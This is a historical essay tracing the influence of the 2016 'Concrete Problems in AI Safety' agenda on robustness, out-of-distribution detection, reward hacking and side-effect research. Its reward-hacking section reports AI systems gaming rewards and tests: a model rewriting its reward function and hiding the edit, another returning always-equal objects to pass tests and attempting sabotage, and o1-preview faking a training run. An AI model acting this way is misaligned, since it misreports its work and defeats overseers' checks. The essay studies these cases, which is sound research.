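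In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a quick way of producing such changes, the fast gradient sign method. Let L be the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. The method calculates, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase L, and then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the harmful direction:

altered image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL).

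Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. In a linear model with 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, moving every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction changes the total score by 10.

Amodei and colleagues did not make adversarial examples one of their five problems. They mentioned them mainly under reward hacking, because an agent might exploit the same weakness in a learned reward function. They listed deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems under security, a related topic outside the paper's scope. They thank Goodfellow for discussions, and they also thank Ilya Sutskever, one of Szegedy's coauthors. They probably learned about adversarial examples from the researchers who had made the topic well known.

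The best-known later defence is in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They described training as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

choose the network θ to minimise the average of [ max over allowed changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image and y its correct label. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the defender adjusts the network to lower the loss on the altered images. The attacker uses projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps of the same kind as Goodfellow's single step. If a step pushes the total change past the allowed size, the method moves the image back to the nearest allowed point.

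The attacker might miss a much more damaging change. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended in many different places but with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This result doesn't rule out a rare, much more damaging change that following the gradient would not find.

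On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network was right 99.2 percent of the time on unaltered images and 6.4 percent of the time against Goodfellow's attack. The network trained on adversarial examples scored 89.3 percent against the strongest attack the researchers tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the defended network scored 45.8 percent against a strong attack. It was also less accurate on unaltered photographs, at 87.3 percent compared with 95.2 percent for an undefended network.

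Mądry and colleagues did not cite the agenda. They were concerned with security, and their examples were self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. They traced their formula to work on statistical decisions that Abraham Wald began publishing in 1939, and credited two groups with using a version of it for adversarial training in papers posted in November 2015. At least ten of the papers they cited on adversarial examples came out before the agenda, so the field was already growing quickly. The agenda probably added little to this work.

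### Two papers on overconfidence

Four months after the agenda, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked whether a network's own probabilities could reveal when it had misclassified an input or been given one unlike its training data. A classifier usually produces a raw score for each possible label and converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax is exponential, so modest differences between scores lead to extreme probabilities. With two labels, a lead of 3 gives a confidence of 95 percent and a lead of 6 gives 99.8 percent. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classified handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91 percent.

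Their baseline takes the highest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a warning. They tested it by calculating how often a randomly chosen normal input gets a higher value than a randomly chosen unusual one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The baseline scored 90 percent at distinguishing digits from random noise, because the network was even more confident about real digits than about noise. Inflated confidence can therefore still be useful for ranking inputs.

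The baseline scored 95 percent when a network trained on photographs of objects received photographs of scenes, and 85 percent when a network trained on digits received printed letters. It did much worse when the new text resembled the training data, scoring only 61 percent when a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text received blog posts. It averaged 80 percent when one speech recogniser received noisy or Chinese speech. Adding a network trained to distinguish clean speech from artificially distorted speech raised this to 97 percent.

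The paper cites the agenda twice in its opening paragraph, once for the danger of confident mistakes and once for the claim that estimating a model's errors matters to AI safety. Both illustrate the harm with a medical model that makes a confident diagnosis when it should have asked a human to check.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments are also close to the agenda's suggestions. Amodei and colleagues had proposed building a speech recogniser that gives reliable confidence estimates on noisy and accented speech, then applying the same method to other tasks, such as sentiment analysis and image recognition. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their baseline on all three tasks. They added recordings of airports, restaurants and trains to clean speech, and ran a film-review classifier on reviews of other products. This match is much more specific than any in the research on safe exploration, apart from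 the Safety Gym benchmark, which Amodei co-wrote.

The choice of tasks has other explanations. Gimpel already worked on language, and one of the datasets was a collection of labelled tweets he had published with others in 2011. Hendrycks and Gimpel also cite research from 1997 and 2010 on confidence in speech recognition. But these earlier interests do not explain why the paper presents its problem as one of AI safety, or why it shares an example with the agenda.

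In December 2016, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, all at DeepMind, proposed another way to reduce overconfidence in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks, usually five, on the same data from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. The networks mostly give the same answer on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones each may be confident in a different answer. If five networks each give 95 percent to a different digit, the average for each of those digits is only about 19 percent.

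Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained such ensembles on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. The ensembles became less certain about the letters as networks were added, while a popular earlier method remained confident about some of them. The networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Ensembles were also more accurate on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, where the error rate fell from 22.2 percent with one network to 19.1 percent with five.

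The introduction to Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' paper cites the agenda, and uses its wording, for the point that confident mistakes can be "harmful or offensive". The agenda also included the question of whether bootstrapping, which means training each network on a different random sample of the data, would help to estimate performance on new distributions. They tried it and found that it gave worse results than training every network on all the data.

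However, the DeepMind group did not need the agenda to think of this experiment. The idea in the agenda came from a paper by Ian Osband, whom the group thanks in its acknowledgements. Charles Blundell had co-written a paper on uncertainty in neural networks in 2015, and Balaji Lakshminarayanan's doctoral thesis was about decision trees and forests, for which ensembles are a standard technique. The group also gives mostly practical reasons for the work, with weather forecasting and medical diagnosis as examples.

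Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper as concurrent and independent. This looks like the independent discovery Merton described, but "Concrete Problems" could have prompted both papers, since both cite it. The citations may not show what prompted the work, however, because authors sometimes add references or rewrite an introduction after review. Both papers thank their reviewers, so the surviving texts are revised versions.

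### Fog, snow and blur

Hendrycks returned to robustness with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). The paper introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of ordinary damage, including noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five levels of severity. Mądry and colleagues had measured accuracy after the worst change an attacker could find, whereas ImageNet-C measures average accuracy after changes chosen without regard to the network being tested.

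Hendrycks and Dietterich compared later networks with AlexNet, from 2012. One of them, ResNet-50, made only 77 percent as many errors as AlexNet on the damaged images, but it was also much better on clean images, with an error rate of 23.9 percent against 43.5. When they counted only the additional errors that the damage caused, ResNet-50's figure was 105 percent of AlexNet's, so it was more accurate in general but coped no better with the damage.

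Some larger networks did improve on this second measure. The figure was 85 percent for DenseNet-161 and 80 percent for ResNeXt-101. Their designers mainly wanted higher accuracy on ImageNet, so part of the progress on robustness would have come without any research on safety.

The ImageNet-C paper does not cite the agenda. Hendrycks had known of the agenda since 2016, so the omission doesn't show that his work was independent of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave the use of networks in safety-critical systems as a reason for the benchmark, and the Future of Life Institute funded them, as it had funded Saunders and colleagues' work on safe exploration. But the benchmark also had precedents outside safety research. Speech researchers had shared datasets of noisy recordings since 2000, and several groups published studies of damaged images in 2016 and 2017. One of these groups made Google's commercial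 image-recognition service fail by adding random noise to pictures. That research would probably have led to a standard benchmark within a few years.

### Learning from several environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization*, a 2019 paper by Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou and two colleagues, addressed a common cause of failure under shift. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Arjovsky and colleagues divided the training data into environments, such as photographs from different places, and looked for features that support the same best classifier in all of them. The shape of a cow would meet this condition, but grass would not if its link with cows varied from place to place. Their method did far better than ordinary training in their main experiment, where the colour of a handwritten digit was a good clue to its label in the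 training data but misleading in the test data.

Amodei and colleagues had made similar suggestions, to train on several distributions and to study causes and counterfactuals, but they took some of these ideas from Bottou. They cite his research on counterfactual reasoning from 2012 and 2013, and his 2015 talk for the view that a learning system should come with a clear statement of the conditions under which it works. So Bottou had the interests that led to the 2019 paper before the agenda appeared.

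WILDS, a benchmark released in 2020 by a large group led from Stanford, collected shifts that occur in practice, such as those between tissue samples from different hospitals or photographs from different wildlife cameras. Models trained in the ordinary way were much less accurate on data from new hospitals or cameras, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. Liang, Steinhardt's collaborator, was one of its senior authors, but the purpose was to make models work where people use them. Hospitals and ecologists would have needed this even if nobody had written an agenda about accidents.

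### How much the agenda redirected

Most of this evidence suggests that the agenda added almost nothing. Importance weighting, domain adaptation and adversarial training all came before it, and engineers had strong practical reasons to keep working on them. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, deep ensembles, Mądry and colleagues' defence and ImageNet-C use none of the econometric methods that Amodei and colleagues discussed at length.

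Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper is the best reason to think the agenda had some effect. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), it coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showed researchers how to evaluate it for deep networks. Hendrycks co-wrote that survey, so it is not an independent judgement, but other researchers built on the baseline. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) starts from the same observation about softmax and reports much better results on images than the baseline. It notes that engineers often have little control over the data a network receives after deployment, and it cites the agenda for the point that classifiers should be aware of their uncertainty on new kinds of input. Its authors therefore knew the agenda, as did the researchers who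 wrote the baseline and deep-ensembles papers, but engineers would have needed such a method anyway.

Without the agenda, Hendrycks and Gimpel might have chosen a different project, but somebody else would probably have tested deep networks on unfamiliar inputs soon afterwards. The deep-ensembles paper came out two months after theirs, and its authors had enough earlier work on uncertainty that they would probably have written it anyway. The 2021 survey also mentions concurrent research on open-set recognition (spotting inputs that belong to none of the known classes), which adjusted softmax probabilities for a similar purpose. The work might have been called open-set recognition or anomaly detection, and it might have lacked a simple baseline that worked for images, text and speech.

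A short delay to one method would be a small effect. The effect would be larger if the agenda helped turn Hendrycks towards safety, since he went on to produce ImageNet-C and co-write a later agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The opening of his 2016 paper is consistent with that, but he could equally have been interested in safety already and cited the agenda because it was the obvious reference.

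### Robustness research in 2025

Both lines of research were still active in late 2025. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is about the uncertainty that comes from a model having seen too little data, rather than from noise in the data. It cites Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' method, a later study of whether uncertainty estimates remain reliable under dataset shift, and a 1992 paper by David MacKay on choosing which data to collect.

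*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) cites Mądry and colleagues, along with research on reducing the computation that adversarial training needs and on detecting altered images. It also cites studies of adversarial patches, which are patterns an attacker can print and place in front of a camera. The attacker doesn't need access to the image file, so a defence that only checks files for tampering would miss the patch.

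## Reward hacking: old observations, reward shaping and a new name

By 2016, economists, roboticists, circuit designers and AI theorists had all described systems that scored well by doing the wrong thing. The earliest of these descriptions was about forty years old, but reward hacking still had no textbook, benchmark or agreed name. For one type of case, researchers had proved that a mathematical remedy worked. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned many of the cases but not the remedy.

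### Bleach, radios and rats

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in 1979. Amodei and colleagues applied Goodhart's law to their example of a cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more usually uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn a high reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

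Engineers who used evolutionary algorithms met the same problem. These algorithms randomly change a population of designs and keep those that score best. In 1998 Robert Feldt reported on a program that evolved to land aircraft in a simulator. It produced forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a circuit that was supposed to generate a regular signal. It instead evolved into a radio that picked up the signal of a nearby computer.

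Internet companies had a version of the problem too. If a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, the larger type attracts more clicks, so a briefly popular advertisement can stay on top permanently. Léon Bottou and colleagues analysed such feedback loops in 2012. Amodei and colleagues thought that companies could usually catch an obviously broken loop in testing, or replace the system after losing some revenue.

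Theorists had mostly studied wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) traces the word to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised the idea with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change what it observes. A standard RL agent uses the box to give itself high-reward observations instead of pursuing the outcome the reward was meant to encourage. The same year, Daniel Dewey proposed that an agent should be uncertain about what is valuable and learn it from experience, instead of maximising a reward signal. In 2014 he argued that designing good rewards would become more important and more difficult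 as RL systems became more general.

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University proposed a remedy for wireheading in May 2016, a month before the agenda. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about the true goal. Such an agent could choose actions that bias the evidence in its favor, so Everitt and Hutter allowed only actions that it expects to leave its estimate of the goal unchanged on average. The agent therefore can't expect to gain by biasing its own evidence.

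Amodei and colleagues cited nearly all of this work and thanked Orseau and Dewey, among others. But they did not cite the experiment that most resembles reward hacking by later RL agents.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that begins by acting at random almost never reaches a distant goal, so it has very little reward to learn from. They therefore gave it extra reward for riding towards the goal. Adding reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

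Randløv and Alstrøm didn't penalise the agent for riding away from the goal. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest of each circle. They wrote that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Let R be the original reward. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives R plus the bonus

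F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With this bonus, the policies that are best for the new reward are exactly those that are best for the old one.

Toryn Klassen's lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), includes a small example in which a bicycle has to pass through four positions in a row and then reach a goal. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, the final move to the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). Riding straight to the goal takes three ordinary moves and the final one, for a total reward of 97.

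Suppose the designer adds a naive bonus of 3 for every move forward between positions. A forward move now gives a reward of 2, and a backward move still gives −1. The agent gains 1 each time it rides forward and back again, the smallest possible loop, and it can repeat this forever.

For the potential-based bonus, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move gives up 3 as well as the usual 1. The loop now loses 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. The totals for an agent that makes some loops before riding to the goal are:

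| Loops before the goal | Original reward | With naive bonus | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 1 | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 10 | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Both bonuses give the agent the same encouragement on the direct route. Only the naive one makes delay profitable.

The general proof works by cancellation. Discounting multiplies the second bonus by γ, the third by γ², and so on. Starting from state s₀, the first two bonuses add up to

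γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle state cancels out. Each further step cancels another potential, so after T steps the bonuses total γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The bonuses therefore change the return by −Φ(s₀), whichever route the agent takes. This change is the same for all policies starting from the same state, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because a learning agent rarely finds the best one.

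Without the γ in the formula, an agent could gain reward by going in a loop. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back. If the added reward were just the difference in potential, the agent would gain 3 and then lose 3 × 0.9, or 2.7, for a net gain of 0.3. With the correct formula, it gains 2.7 on the first move and loses 3 × 0.9 on the second, so the net gain is zero.

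Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. They used this result to explain several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate, but a good one helps. If Φ equals the total reward the agent could still collect from each state, the shaped problem becomes very easy to learn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed why this kind of shaping is harmless. Many RL algorithms keep an estimate of the return from each action and improve it with experience. Adding a potential-based bonus affects learning in the same way as using the potential to set the initial estimates, which later experience can correct.

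### A correct answer to a narrower question

Under Ng and colleagues' theorem, potential-based shaping preserves whichever policy is best under the designer's original reward, even if that reward favors the wrong behavior. Suppose a racing game gives 100 points to an agent that finishes the course and 120 to one that circles in a lagoon. A potential-based bonus with Φ = 30 at the start lowers these totals to 70 and 90, so circling still scores 20 points more.

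The bicycle's reward could be repaired because the original objective, reaching the goal, was right. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems" has no such objective. If the designer rewards it for seeing no mess, switching off its vision is the best policy even without an added bonus. Shaping also doesn't protect against an agent that tampers with the sensor or program that produces its reward, because the formula then no longer describes the reward the agent receives.

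Amodei and colleagues addressed this wider problem by listing six general sources of reward hacking. The agent may see only part of what matters, or be so complicated that its reward function contains exploitable bugs. The reward may depend on abstract concepts that a neural network has learned imperfectly. The other three sources were Goodhart's law, feedback loops, and the possibility that an agent might interfere with the physical device that calculates its reward. They argued against treating each case as one designer's mistake, since researchers could look for general remedies if the mistakes had common causes.

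"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made ten suggestions for dealing with reward hacking, including capping the reward, combining several different rewards, and using a second agent to search for situations that score well but that people would judge badly. It also suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses in a system that would alert its operators if the agent exploited one. None of these suggestions follows from the theory of reward shaping.

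Still, the agenda cites neither the bicycle paper nor the theorem, although it cites a paper that Ng and Russell wrote a year later on inferring rewards from behaviour. The bicycle paper weakens the agenda's claim that earlier work on reward hacking was mostly theoretical. Eighteen years before the agenda, it reported an experiment in which an RL agent exploited its reward function, and it explained why this happened.

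### Where the name came from

Amodei and colleagues cited sources for "wireheading" and Goodhart's law but none for "reward hacking". The theoretical papers they cited use other terms in their titles, such as "delusion", "reward engineering" and "utility function security". Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about suffering and AI, used "wirehead" and described organisms that "fake their reward signals". In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Nick Bostrom used "perverse instantiation" for a machine fulfilling a goal in a way its makers did not intend.

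"Reward hacking" was therefore probably new as a technical term in June 2016, though the phrase is obvious enough that somebody may well have used it earlier in a blog post or conversation. Its breadth was also new, and more important. Amodei and colleagues defined it as a generalisation of wireheading, so that one term covered the evolved radio, the advertising system and the self-deluding agent.

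Other researchers didn't adopt the name "reward hacking" at once. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) called the problem "reward gaming". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) named the agenda as one of its sources for the problem but used the terms "reward gaming" and "reward corruption". Everitt later used "reward hacking" for the whole category and divided it into reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the process that calculates its reward, and reward tampering, in which the agent changes that process.

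DeepMind eventually settled on a different term, "specification gaming", which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This is almost the agenda's definition of reward hacking, but it doesn't require a reward. Their examples include King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a student who copies homework to get a good mark.

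So many alternative names appeared in four years that the problem would probably have acquired one without the agenda. But these groups may not have discovered the problem independently. Krakovna, Orseau and Shane Legg all gave detailed comments on the agenda, and all three co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* the following year.

### The boat race

The best-known example appeared six months after the agenda, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had included CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, in an internal benchmark for RL agents. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect that aim.

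The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players. Clark and Amodei suggested training agents on human demonstrations, asking people to evaluate the agent's behaviour, or learning a "common sense" reward from many similar games.

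The post refers readers to the agenda for a longer discussion, but it calls the reward function "misspecified" or "faulty" and never uses the phrase "reward hacking". Any RL researcher in 1999 would have understood those terms. The experiment didn't depend on the agenda either. OpenAI was training agents on racing games to measure their performance, and the boat would have circled anyway. Amodei would very likely have recognised what the boat was doing even if he had never published the agenda.

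The boat example also closely resembles problems in the older literature on reward shaping. The targets presumably served to guide players along the course, much like the bonus for riding towards the goal. Krakovna and colleagues list badly designed reward shaping among the causes of specification gaming. If a designer had written down a reward for winning and added the targets as a bonus, Ng and colleagues' theorem would have exposed the mistake. But this requires first writing down a reward for the intended outcome, which is easy for winning a race and much harder for cleaning an office.

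Leike and colleagues built two small tests of reward gaming into their environments. In one, a simplified boat race, the agent can earn as much reward by moving back and forth as by completing laps. In the other, the agent has to water tomatoes but can step on a square that makes them all look watered. The tomato test is very close to the experiment the agenda proposed, in which a delusion box is a natural part of the environment. However, Orseau had invented the delusion box with Ring in 2011 and was now a researcher at DeepMind, so he could have built such a test without the agenda's suggestion.

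Theoretical work on wireheading also continued. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, classified the ways an RL agent's behaviour can depart from its designer's aims, including delusion boxes and wireheading. Experiments came more slowly, and demonstrations of wireheading were still limited in late 2025, according to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. If the agenda's request for more experiments had an effect, it was on other forms of reward hacking.

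### Collections of cases

Two collections from 2018 made it much easier to argue that such behaviour was common. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Joel Lehman and many colleagues, mostly from research on artificial evolution, gathered anecdotes that included Feldt's aircraft. Many of the stories were years or decades old, and researchers had been telling them to each other without publishing them. This community had reasons for swapping such stories that didn't depend on an AI safety agenda.

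Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. It began with 30 cases, and readers soon contributed 20 more through an online form. She had drawn on earlier lists by Lehman, the writer Gwern Branwen and others, and mostly put the entries into a common format. Speakers who had needed to invent examples could now point to many real ones. Krakovna's comments on the agenda show that she knew it well, but the examples came from people who had been collecting them for other reasons. Some version of the list would probably have appeared within a few years anyway.

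### Uncertain rewards and formal definitions

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and three colleagues, has a clearer link to the agenda. It treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only in the kind of environment the designer had in mind. A designer might write a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, without thinking about lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava, since nothing in the formula discourages it. The paper's robot considers many rewards the designer could have meant, some of which penalize lava heavily, and cautiously steers around it.

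That paper's summary presents the method as a way to reduce both side effects and reward hacking, two of the agenda's five headings. Amodei and colleagues had thanked Hadfield-Menell for discussions and proposed making agents uncertain about their rewards, but they had also cited two of his 2016 papers on agents that learn what people want. Russell had studied rewards since at least 1999. The agenda probably influenced how this group described its work, and perhaps which failures it tested, but the group was already working on the underlying idea.

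Later research on language models had a more practical origin. Companies began to train these models with reward models, which are networks fitted to people's judgements of a system's outputs. A reward model only approximates those judgements, so a system that maximises its score can start to produce worse answers. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They could then raise the score from a small model and see how the large one's score changed.

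In one of their experiments, a language model produced many answers and the small reward model picked the best. Let d measure how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones. Gao and colleagues found that the true score roughly followed

true score = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score rises to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls, and by d = 10 all the improvement has disappeared. This is Goodhart's law as a curve. Moderate pressure on the measure helps, and further pressure does harm.

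Schulman co-wrote both "Concrete Problems" and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", so a connection is likely. But OpenAI would have needed to know when to stop optimising a reward model even if he had never thought about accidents. The word "overoptimization" fits ordinary engineering, and the researchers presented the effect as an instance of Goodhart's law.

Joar Skalse and colleagues published a formal definition in the same year, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J̃(π) its expected return under the proxy, the reward the designer actually uses. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

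J̃(π′) > J̃(π) but J(π′) < J(π).

A change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true return. In the racing game, π finishes the race and π′ circles in the lagoon.

Under this definition, if an agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. Even a proxy that is very similar to the true reward can be hackable. The conditions are less strict if the agent has only a limited set of policies to choose from. A hackable proxy won't necessarily cause trouble in practice, because the agent may never find the policies that exploit it.

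Skalse and colleagues open with the CoastRunners boat and Bird and Layzell's radio, both of which link their paper to Amodei's earlier work. David Krueger, a co-author, had given detailed comments on the agenda. The mathematics has another source in Ng and colleagues' theorem. Skalse and Russell both worked on *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), which extends that theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged. It concerns when two rewards have the same best policy, while the reward-hacking paper concerns the closely related question of when they rank two policies in opposite orders. Somebody working on the theory of rewards could have gone from one question to the other without the agenda, though the agenda supplied the problem's name and part of its motivation.

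The name was not quite settled. The conference version of the paper has "reward gaming" in its title, but according to its introduction, researchers call such failures "reward hacking".

### Cheating by frontier models

In 2024 Anthropic, which Amodei and Olah had helped to found, trained a language model in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. The model first learned to flatter users. Without further training, it then began to alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished a task. After training on that environment, it sometimes rewrote its own reward function, and occasionally it also edited a file to hide the change. It tampered with its reward function in only 45 of 32,768 trials, but none of its training environments had allowed it to do so.

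These environments were artificial, but by June 2025 METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, was reporting that recent frontier models cheated on its ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting errors in the scoring code. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes an earlier METR test in which researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a training script run faster without changing what it did. After several failed attempts, o1-preview changed the script to copy an existing trained model and add a little random noise, so that it looked as though training had taken place.

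Anthropic reported in November 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. One trick was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every test comparing it with the right answer passes. The model also began to behave badly in other situations, including by attempting sabotage, although the training had not rewarded it for doing so. The 2016 agenda had not predicted that reward hacking might cause more general misalignment.

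Cheating has also made models' capabilities hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

### Could laboratories have ignored it?

An organisation can't report a result like METR's without deciding what counts as cheating. A company that sells a programming assistant has a similar problem, because its customers want code that works rather than code that merely passes the tests. By 2025, laboratories would therefore have had to study this behaviour regardless of what was written in 2016, so the agenda must have had almost no effect on whether the subject exists today.

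It could still have affected the timing. A researcher who already has the concept of reward hacking may see an odd result as an instance of a general problem, where another would fix the bug and move on. Amodei and colleagues made a similar point when they argued against blaming individual designers. The bicycle case partly supports this. Randløv and Alstrøm understood their agent's behaviour, and Ng and colleagues found a general remedy, but both groups treated the case as a problem with reward shaping. Neither paper led to a broad study of wrong rewards in the following 17 years.

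However, there was probably little to study while agents were simple. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that some RL agents were already winning video games by exploiting glitches. Once such agents were common, the cases accumulated quickly. Lehman and colleagues collected their anecdotes within two years of the agenda, mostly from experiments unrelated to it.

An early definition is also less useful if people use the term inconsistently, as they do with "reward hacking". *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two current meanings. In the first, which is close to the agenda's, training reinforces behaviour that scores well under the reward function but that the developers did not want. In the second, which the essay calls "task gaming", a model cheats on a task somebody has given it in words. METR has used "reward hacking" for any way in which models "cheat" on tasks,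 while noting that its tests give the models no reward.

The two often occur together, but a model can learn to flatter people because flattery scores well in training, without cheating on any task. A model can also cheat even if its training rewarded only correct results. The essay's example is that training on documents about reward hacking can make a model more likely to cheat. Someone who uses one name for both may assume that a faulty reward caused every case of cheating, and try to fix the reward when the cause is something else. Part of this confusion would have arisen under any name. "Specification gaming", for instance, covers both meanings just as easily.

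Without "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the boat would still have gone in circles, and Gao and colleagues would still have had a practical reason to measure overoptimisation. The field would most plausibly have lost the early claim that the radio, the advertisements and the delusion box were examples of the same problem. Lehman's and Krakovna's collections suggest that somebody else would have made a similar claim by about 2018, so "Concrete Problems" probably brought it forward by no more than two years. That estimate is uncertain because Krakovna had read the paper before it came out.

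## Side effects: little earlier work and a traceable line of descent

People had reported cases of reward hacking for decades before 2016, but much less had been written about side effects. The earlier work consisted mainly of a puzzle about logic, a 1994 paper on planning programs and some informal writing about very powerful machines. With so few other starting points, it is easier to tell which later work grew out of the agenda.

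### Three precursors

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. A program that reasons in formal logic needs a description of what each action changes and what it leaves alone. If a robot moves a red block, the rule for moving blocks doesn't imply that the block is still red or that the door is still shut, and nobody can write down every such fact. Someone designing an agent has a similar difficulty, because they know what it should do but can't list everything it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues noted the resemblance in a footnote. But the frame problem is about describing actions, and solving it would not make an agent avoid side effects.

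Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, came much closer to the agenda. They imagined a "softbot", or software robot, that is told to free some disk space and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. To prevent this, they proposed two kinds of constraint. Under dont-disturb(C), an agent must never make the condition C false, even if a person orders it to. Under restore(C), it may make C false temporarily but should make it true again before it finishes, unless its orders conflict with that. Neither constraint requires the agent to fix a condition that was already false when it started.

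Suppose C is the condition that every document is on the backup tape or still on the disk. Before the planning program adds an action to its plan, it checks the action's effects against each constraint. Deleting a document that is not on tape would make C false, so the program can copy the document to tape first, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free space.

Weld and Etzioni made the usual assumptions of classical planning, that the agent knows everything relevant about its world, nothing else changes that world, and every action has a predictable result. Somebody also has to write the constraints. An RL agent that learns from camera images has no list of logical facts to check, so researchers could not transfer the method directly. Weld and Etzioni (2009) republished the paper in a volume on multi-agent systems, but none of the main later papers on side effects in RL cites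 it.

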